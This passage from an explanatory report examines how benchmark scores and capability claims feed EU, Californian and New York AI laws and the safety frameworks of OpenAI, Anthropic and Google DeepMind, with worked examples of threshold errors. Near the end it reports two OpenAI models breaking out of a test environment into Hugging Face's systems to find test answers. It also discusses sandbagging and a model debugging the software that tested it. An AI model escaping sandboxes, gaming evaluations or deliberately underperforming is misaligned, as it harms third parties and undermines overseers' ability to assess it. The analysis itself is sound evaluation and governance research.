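Independent evaluators also disagreed about Astra. OpenAI called it "the world's most intelligent" model. LeMagIT (2026), a French trade publication, reported that neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI had found a major advance. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Astra scored the same as Sol, the model it replaced, and about five points below Fable 5.1. But Epoch AI's *AI in math* placed Astra first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164 and Sol's 162.

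The two evaluators could both be right, because their indexes combine different tests. Epoch AI's subject scores are more useful than either index's total. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The day after the launch, Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a version that has harder tasks and more private questions. The new version is harder to game, but its scores can't be compared directly with older ones.

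An independent score can also be too low. Epoch AI's current FrontierMath harness gives a model a Python tool and up to a million tokens per problem, and forces it to answer once it has used 660,000. A developer that allows more tokens may legitimately get a higher score. Evaluators who rent open-weight models from hosting providers face the faults described earlier, such as truncated answers. A single independent run is also as noisy as anyone else's. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of Epoch AI's two runs, but not all the same ones.

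Evaluators' dependence on developers for money and access is harder to fix than differences in test settings. Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding on its benchmark pages and has promised to tell contributors about sponsors before they start work. But it still depends on developers for early access to models such as GPT-5.4, which it tested before release. A company can refuse that access next time without giving a reason, and an evaluator that wants to publish on launch day has to take that risk into account.

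## Where do laws and company safety policies rely on capability claims?

Under safety rules, a capability claim can determine whether a developer has to look for dangers, bring in an independent evaluator or hold back a release. Lawmakers have mostly used computing power or revenue, rather than capability claims, to decide which developers a law covers. Capability becomes relevant later, once a law covers a developer.

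### Limits on computing power and revenue

The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models may carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to July 2026, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

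A developer can estimate the number of operations needed to train a model with a common rule of thumb: multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens of training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the European limit and about an eighth of the Californian one.

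The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar rules in New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois law, SB 315.

| Law | Who or what it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Models above 10^25 operations, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft |
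| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 |

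Developers can run benchmarks only once a model exists, but they can tell before training whether they will pass a limit on computing power, because they reserve the machines in advance. This is the main advantage of using computing power. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell providers to estimate the total computing power before the main training run. If the estimate is over the limit, they must notify the Commission within two weeks and report the figure to two significant digits.

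The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for ability, and its guidelines allow exceptions. They use a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to identify general-purpose models. But a model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if transcribing speech is the only thing it does well. Models below the threshold also count if they can do a wide range of tasks.

Revenue and computing power determine which developers must have a safety framework, but what the framework requires depends largely on the developer's own capability tests. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to assess whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer, not the state, sets these thresholds, tests its model against them and reports the result. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI,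 describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could cover a claim that a model is too weak to help build a weapon. It would probably not cover an inflated programming score, unless the developer used that score as evidence about catastrophic risk.

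### When the law compares models

The 10^25 threshold in the AI Act stands in for a more general test. Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if its abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 calls for evaluation by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Neither article specifies a score, which tests to use or how many models count as the most advanced.

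The EU AI Act's capability test for systemic risk is close to a legal version of "state of the art", although a model only has to match the most advanced models, not surpass them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, uses "state-of-the-art" as another term for the most advanced models at a given time. It adds that a weaker model can also pose systemic risks, for example because very many people use it or other software extends its abilities.

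The guidelines state that the required level is not fixed, and it rises as models improve. The definition does not make clear how far below the leader a model can rank and still qualify, or whether 15th place, where Llama 4 Maverick stood on the Epoch Capabilities Index at its release, would be high enough. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, described below, wrote in a statement published among the *AI Act Documents* that they had assumed only about five to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They also doubted that the 10^25 limit would continue to fit that group.

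A provider whose model passes the limit can try to rebut the presumption under Article 52. It sends "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification and bears the burden of proof. The European Commission asks for "actual or forecasted benchmark results", where a forecast might extrapolate from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's size, training data, expected tools and how much text it can handle at once.

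The Commission then weighs the benchmark scores together with other evidence, including how far the model's training compute exceeds the limit. The provider succeeds only if its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The guidelines set no margin, such as ten points behind the leader, at which a model stops being one of the most advanced, so the Commission has to use its judgement when interpreting the scores.

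A provider can't avoid the classification by pointing to safeguards. A model that could assist with a cyberattack still has the underlying risk even if filters block such requests, and the provider has to manage that risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, it can later reverse its decision because the facts have changed or because the provider gave it substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

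The procedure reverses the usual incentive. At a launch, a company wants its own model to score high and its rivals' models to score low, but a company that wants to avoid classification benefits when its own model scores low and its rivals' score high. For example, GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 would put it either far behind Gemini 4 Argon's best score or slightly ahead of it, and a provider in OpenAI's position could choose which to submit. The information about tools may help the Commission notice such a choice, but the guidelines don't prescribe a common harness.

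The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, lists the criteria. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the computing power used. Later criteria include the number of users and the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, which cover the model's autonomy and access to tools. The annex gives no formula for combining the criteria.

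Designation matters most for models that need little training compute for their capability. Suppose a developer matched the best models with only 5 × 10^24 operations. Its model would meet the definition of high-impact capabilities, and the developer's duties would begin at once. But when the Commission wrote its guidelines, training compute was the only criterion that required a developer to notify it. Either the developer would have to recognise that its model met the definition, or the Commission would have to find out from benchmarks. The Act allows the Commission to change the compute limit and add benchmarks so that the thresholds "reflect the state of the art", but the July 2026 text still sets the limit at 10^25 operations.

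*Recital 111*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full abilities better after its release. A benchmark result submitted before launch may therefore be too low even if it was reported honestly.

### When a company's tests set the threshold

AI companies' safety policies usually describe a dangerous ability and promise safeguards for any model that has it. The descriptions use words rather than numbers, so someone has to judge whether a model's test results fit them.

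OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" level. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as an ability that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical as one that could create new ones. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, when its only users may be OpenAI staff.

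Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. No benchmark measures this directly. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't describe the capability tests in detail. OpenAI's staff can choose tests that suit a new model, but outsiders can't work out beforehand which score would trigger the safeguards. An internal safety group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

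In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It based this on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. "Cannot rule out" is a more cautious standard than "has reached", because uncertainty counts in favour of safeguards. If the standard were "has reached", a developer with weak or incomplete tests could treat its lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing.

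Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, relies even more openly on judgement. Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about the tests that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. One threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model's score on a multiple-choice biology test is evidence about this ability, but it doesn't establish whether a person could carry out the work with the model's help.

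Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closer to a measurement. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, two such years fit into one, for a gain of about 9 × 9 = 81.

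Even this number depends on judgement. The rate of progress is compared with both the expected rate and the fastest rate over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Someone has to choose a measure of overall capability, estimate the earlier trend and decide whether automation or extra staff caused the change. A change of harness could also be mistaken for acceleration, as in the news reports that compared GPT-5.6 Sol's and GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

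Anthropic tried to be more specific in its first policy, naming placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work on its own. It aimed for tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By October 2024 the company had replaced them with tests it considered stronger, although under one reading of the policy it had to amend the text first. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on the threshold decision alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

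Fixed scores can still be useful for deciding when to investigate further. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its third version of September 2025, describes "critical capability levels" in words and sets alert thresholds on early-warning tests. A model that passes an alert threshold may be close to a critical level, so the company investigates further, and people decide the outcome. This avoids treating one benchmark as a complete measure of danger, but it also lets the company explain away a high score.

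Under all three policies, the company makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and the decisions that depend on it. Anthropic must get at least one outside review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish its disagreements, but the policy doesn't give it a veto.

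The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to divide each major risk into tiers defined by a model's capabilities. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Companies must also leave a safety margin in case their tests understated what the model can do.

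That seems to require more precision than Anthropic's policy offers. The two don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic writes that it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that go beyond the policy. So a reader can't infer the company's full legal position from its best-known safety document.

### How a rival's release can change the rules

Several rules depend on what other developers have done. A rival's progress can make them stricter or more lenient.

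| Rule | Change elsewhere in the industry | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-impact capabilities | The most advanced models improve | Its model needs more ability to count as one of them |
| Code of Practice, security | Someone releases a better model for download | Its weaker model becomes exempt from the security commitment |
| OpenAI's framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
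| Anthropic's policy | A rival catches up | A promise to delay for safety may end |

The security exemption in the Code applies to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download, since a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But the Code doesn't specify a test for "inferior". A model could score lower on average than a free rival and still be better at finding software flaws, which is an ability an attacker might want to steal. An average over many tasks, which also has the weaknesses described in the first section, would be a poor basis for this exemption.

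*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) drew attention to a clause that OpenAI added to its framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set four conditions in its announcement: it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

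The argument for such a clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. The weakness is that OpenAI has to judge how dangerous its rival's model is, and it benefits commercially from judging that model very dangerous. A rival's launch announcement would be weak evidence for that judgement. A high score in programming or mathematics would also be weak evidence, because the relevant comparison is of specific dangerous abilities and the safeguards around them.

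Until 2026, Anthropic's policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. The company now considers limiting risk a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's analysts think it is better to be honest about such limits than to leave promises in a policy that the company won't follow, but they add that the net effect depends on how Anthropic applies the change and how other companies respond.

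One of Anthropic's remaining promises depends on being ahead of its competitors. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed to do so. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

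Public benchmarks are poor evidence for that condition, because whether Anthropic is alone probably depends on models that rivals haven't released. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition is met. The "clear evidence" requirement also favours continuing, because the promise to delay does not take effect when Anthropic is uncertain about its rivals, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

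Anthropic can also justify going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals. If it thinks that AI systems like its own create a high level of risk across the industry, it may argue that its contribution is relatively small. It must then describe how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

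### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code of Practice also allows a company to compare a new model with a "safe reference model", usually one of its own older models. If the company shows that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" on a particular risk, it doesn't need an independent external evaluation of that risk, and it can avoid some duties to publish information and give outside researchers access.

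The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have been through the full risk assessment. The company must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A competitor's closed model is effectively ruled out, because the company would need access to the model itself and to all the information required for a full assessment.

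To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different danger. It must also score "lower than or equal to" the reference model on all relevant benchmarks, within "a negligible margin of error". Small gains in ability don't disqualify it if they don't materially increase the risk. The company must also not know of any other difference between the models, such as in design or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

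Random error makes the benchmark condition difficult to apply. Suppose a new model and an existing one are equally capable, and both are tested on five benchmarks whose random errors are independent. If ties are rare, the new model has roughly an even chance of scoring higher on each benchmark. The probability that it scores higher on none of them is (1/2)^5, or about 3%, so almost every model that deserved to qualify would fail the condition if it were read literally.

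A six-point lead on a benchmark with about 200 questions can be luck, but a company that set a margin wide enough to ignore every such lead could overlook a real improvement. Samwald and colleagues deal with this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. They don't give a number for that margin or for the "negligible" one. A company could meet the condition more convincingly by using longer tests and comparing the models question by question.

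Here too, the company has an incentive to score low. To counter this, the Code requires the company to run these benchmarks under the Code's general rules for model evaluations, which call for up-to-date methods. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the duties it had skipped.

### A second meaning of "state of the art"

The Code of Practice mostly uses "state of the art" to describe how a company tests and protects its models, whereas launch announcements use it to describe a model's score. The Code's glossary defines the term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at the time.

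The Code applies "state of the art" to risk modelling, risk estimates, model evaluations and elicitation, which is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. A developer can therefore break the Code by testing a state-of-the-art model badly, or meet the Code's standard with a model that leads on no benchmark. A developer may use a less advanced method if it is enough to rule out the risk conclusively.

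When eliciting a model's capabilities, the company must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and test it with the kind of tools it will have in real use. The Code mentions adjusting the test budget, the harness and the prompts, and training the model further. A low score from a minimal harness would not show that a model is safe if customers will use it with memory and a code interpreter. The Code also requires companies to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

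This requirement also becomes stricter as the field improves. If another laboratory finds a better way to reveal dangerous abilities, a test that was adequate last year may no longer be state of the art. The Code requires companies to keep a record of why they chose their methods and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, but it doesn't list approved methods.

### Who would run the tests?

Companies run most of the tests behind these decisions. For a full risk assessment, the Code also requires independent external evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe or the company searched early enough and found nobody qualified. It defines independent evaluators as those with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer might not meet that definition. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for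 most evaluations. The AI Act gives the European Commission the power to evaluate models itself, and The Next Web reported in August 2026 that this power had taken effect.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals in the US Congress that would give the federal government a larger role. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

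| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | A regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for unintended actions of models that affect third parties |

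The MONITOR Act would most change when a decision is made, because a company would have to convince the government before release, whereas under the Californian and New York laws it publishes its framework and applies it. The SAFE AI Act would most change who sees the evidence, because evaluators inside a company could examine models that the public and rival companies can't use. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

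The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, officials would need to compare models released at different times, which is harder than ranking models on the same day. For instance, a regulator comparing scores from before and after the FrontierMath corrections could mistake a change in the test for progress in the models.

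## How do unreliable claims lead to wrong threshold decisions?

A threshold turns a score into a yes-or-no decision, so an error of a few points changes the decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. A company or regulator may then act on a dangerous ability that the model doesn't have (a false alarm) or miss one that it does have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, points out that people differ in which of these errors they are more willing to tolerate.

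A false alarm mostly harms the developer and its users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones did, but also hinder harmless users. If Sol couldn't do serious damage, the safeguards would be hindering those users needlessly. When a company misses a real danger, the harm can extend to people who have never used the model.

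### Which practices lead to which error?

Anything that raises a score makes a false alarm likelier, and anything that lowers it makes a missed danger likelier.

| Source of error | Effect on the score | Likelier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Settings more generous than a real attacker would have | Too high | False alarm |
| Contamination | Too high | False alarm |
| Reporting the best of many versions or runs | Too high | False alarm |
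| Weak elicitation, such as a plain harness or small test budget | Too low | Missed danger |
| Faulty tasks that reject right answers | Too low | Missed danger |
| Testing an outdated model and generalising to newer ones | Too low | Missed danger |

Generous settings are often right for a safety test, because the higher score they produce is the accurate one if attackers can get the same tools and budget.

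Refusals can distort a score in either direction. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the questions on a biology test and answers 60% of the rest correctly. It scores 42% if refusals count as failures and 72% if they count as successes, but its real ability is probably near 60%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This makes false alarms more likely, but it is sensible because somebody may find a way around the refusals.

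The score in a launch announcement and the score in a safety assessment may also come from different teams with different incentives. A high benchmark score helps a launch, but a high score on a safety test can delay it. People preparing a launch therefore have more reason than safety testers to look for a better harness or prompt. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that a prompt urging the model to use its tools, ideally more than 100 times, raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 81.4%. A safety team needs to search for such gains at least as hard. This does not prove that any company has deliberately weakened a safety test. A model may also score below its ability on a test.

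Inflated scores can hide a danger when a decision depends on comparing models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most company safety frameworks consider what a new model adds to the abilities of existing AI. If an existing model's score is too high, the new model seems to add less danger than it does. The paper also warns that such comparisons could lead companies to gradually accept intolerable risks, because each model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before.

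### A worked example

Suppose a company adds safeguards to any model that scores at least 75% on a hazard test of 200 tasks. A new model solves 136 tasks (68%) in a plain harness and 164 (82%) in a harness that engineers have tuned for a month. The company would release the model with safeguards if it used the tuned harness's score, but without them if it used the plain harness's score. Both scores are more than two standard errors from 75%, so chance is unlikely to explain either outcome.

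The 82% score is the better guide if an attacker could build or buy a similar harness. But if the engineers tuned their harness to these particular tasks, some of the 14-point gain would disappear in a real attack, and the safeguards might be unnecessary. Running both harnesses on new tasks would help tell these cases apart.

Now suppose the test rejects correct answers to 60 of the 200 tasks, or 30%. If those tasks are about as hard as the others, the model gets credit for 68% of the remaining 140 in the plain harness, or 95 tasks, for a score of 48%. In the tuned harness it scores 57%. A model that solved every task would score only 70%, so no model could reach the threshold by answering correctly.

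In another version of the test, the marking is correct but the answers to 50 tasks have leaked into the training data. If the model has memorised all 50 and solves 68% of the other 150, it scores 76% in the plain harness and crosses the threshold.

| Condition of the test | Plain harness | Tuned harness | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 68%, no safeguards | 82%, safeguards | 100% |
| Rejects correct answers to 30% of tasks | 48%, no safeguards | 57%, no safeguards | 70%, no safeguards |
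| Answers to 25% of tasks have leaked | 76%, safeguards | 87%, safeguards | 100% |

The company knows its model's score but not whether the test is flawed. A model that scored 68% on the version that rejects correct answers would have solved 136 of the 140 tasks it could get credit for, or 97%. A score of 82% on that version would be a warning sign, because the model could not have earned it through correct answers alone.

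A margin below the threshold solves part of this problem. If the company investigates every model that scores 60% or more, the plain result of 68% leads to further tests, which could include the tuned harness. The company will also spend time investigating some harmless models. But the margin doesn't catch the model that scores 48% on the faulty test. To catch it, the company would have to start investigating at 47%, which could include many harmless models. Removing the 60 faulty tasks works better, because it restores the scores of 68% and 82%.

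Google DeepMind's alert thresholds provide a margin of this kind. The company may change them if models improve so quickly that its "safety buffer" becomes too small. The right size of the buffer depends on how much a determined attacker could raise a model's score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company's framework only 50% for showing that its elicitation matches what attackers might do, because the company commits to intensive methods without explaining why they are enough.

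### Tests that turned out to be faulty

Proving that an unreliable score caused harm requires showing that the score was wrong, that it changed the decision, and that damage followed. Several of the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 meet one of these conditions, but none clearly meets all three.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it ruled out a High level of self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), citing two tests. In Monorepo-Bench, the model had to reproduce changes to the company's own code. In OpenAI-Proof Q&A, it had to explain 20 real problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day.

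Five months later, OpenAI wrote that some of the 20 problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A could not be solved under test conditions. It didn't say how many, but each one would have lowered the highest possible score by five percentage points. Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated, meaning that models were scoring too near the top for the test to tell them apart. OpenAI introduced a revised set of five tests.

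This is good evidence that a company used a faulty test in a threshold decision, and the fault made the company more likely to miss a danger. The decision was probably still right, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, also stayed below the High threshold on the revised tests. However, OpenAI also designed those tests and interpreted the results.

An easy test can also hide an improvement. In April 2025 OpenAI determined that its o3 model did not reach its High threshold in any category. One of the tests it used was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) explains that OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran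 both models on the harder version it recommends, in which they must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

SecureBio published its recommendation after o3's release, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it. There is no evidence that the harder version would have changed the decision, which also drew on other tests. But a reader who saw two scores of 59% would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

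OpenAI wrote in its audit of SWE-bench Pro that flawed evaluations "can give a false understanding of capabilities, misrepresenting safety cases". A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI didn't name a safety case that SWE-bench Pro had distorted, and the benchmark isn't among the self-improvement tests listed for GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.6. The statement is therefore evidence only that such harm is plausible. It carries some weight because OpenAI relies on such tests for its own release decisions.

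### When the tests reach their ceiling

A saturated test can no longer rule out an ability, so the decision depends more on judgement. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had set test scores below which it could easily rule this out, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The company therefore relied mainly on its impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools.

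The survey covered only 16 Anthropic employees, who were judging their own employer's product. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, a result of zero out of 16 would be compatible with up to about 17% of all staff disagreeing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of Anthropic's risk report, notes that the company's conclusion about risk rests primarily on this survey because most of the tests were saturated.

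The harness made a large difference here too. On one automated test, an experimental harness more than doubled the standard one's result, reaching a 427-fold speedup according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on the system card. The threshold for that task was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. The standard harness must have produced less than a 214-fold speedup, so only the experimental harness took the model past 300. Some of the surveyed employees thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the full threshold with sufficiently powerful tools.

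The decision still looks right in hindsight. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5, a more capable model, was still well below the company's human engineers at AI research, and Anthropic reports that METR's external testing was consistent with this. Doing one narrow task very fast is also different from doing a researcher's whole job. The case mainly shows that the tests contributed little to the decision.

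Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that this could let a model with harmful goals influence its own assessment, but found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's threshold decisions on chemical and biological weapons have become less certain with newer models. Its higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of it but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

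*Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the testing. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. On one automated test, the model had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50. The people it was compared with had two to three hours, worth several hundred dollars at a research scientist's pay. The reviewers estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources. A larger budget might have raised the model's score, but Anthropic hadn't published the results at different budgets needed to tell.

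An error in one model's rating can also spread to weaker models if the company uses that rating to assess them. Anthropic ruled out Claude Sonnet 5 reaching the automated-research threshold because the model scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical in cybersecurity and applied that finding to two smaller models, Terra and Luna. This saves work and is logical if the stronger model's rating is correct.

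### A rating followed by a real attack

The most serious case concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity but below Critical in its system card of 9 July 2026. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. In OpenAI's main test for the Critical level, Sol worked for days on widely used software and found promising weaknesses, but didn't turn them into a complete working attack.

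Later that month OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. A score obtained this way would be worthless as a test result, but the break-in was more convincing evidence of hacking ability than the score.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several specialists who thought the models had reached Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that a plain reading of OpenAI's definition supported this. But Johnston acknowledged that the words "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were severe enough. The other route to Critical has no severity condition, but it requires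 a novel attack on a well-protected target, and people can disagree about whether this attack qualifies.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the rating. It kept Sol at High, and its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gives a new release of the model the same rating. The unreleased model didn't receive a Critical rating either, since OpenAI said on 1 September that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to get one.

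Of the three conditions for proven harm, only the damage is certain here. The incident casts doubt on OpenAI's finding that Sol could not carry out a complete attack by itself on a well-protected target, but two models took part, and the public accounts don't show what each could have done alone. It is also unclear whether a higher rating would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped it, which implies that they weren't protecting the test. A Critical rating would have required safeguards during development, which might have covered the test.

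The system card did contain a relevant warning in a different part of the assessment. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to take actions the user hadn't asked for, although the rate was low. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, recommends adding evidence about behaviour and governance to capability thresholds, because a threshold based only on ability leaves out what the model tends to do with it.

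### Decisions that err on the side of caution

False alarms are harder to document, because an unneeded safeguard rarely produces an incident. OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity may be one. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was at that level, but gave it the rating because it passed all three of the company's tests for it. OpenAI considered passing them "necessary but not sufficient", since the simulated networks had weaker defences than real targets. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI knowingly accepted the risk that its rating was too high.

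OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra shows how a company can reach a sound decision even when one of its tests is unreliable. OpenAI warned in August that the model might be Critical, then paused internal work with it that didn't meet stricter security rules. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

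OpenAI revised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same new version of ExploitBench and then reversed the change, but that hardly affects Astra's rating. The experts' results fit the definition of Critical much more closely than any benchmark score does, and they would still hold even if OpenAI discarded both versions of the test.

### How much can outsiders check?

Outsiders can judge a threshold decision only if the developer explains how it tested the model. Reed and colleagues checked the explanations of chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a list of details a report should contain. Usually two of the three researchers graded each test separately, then all three researchers settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment.

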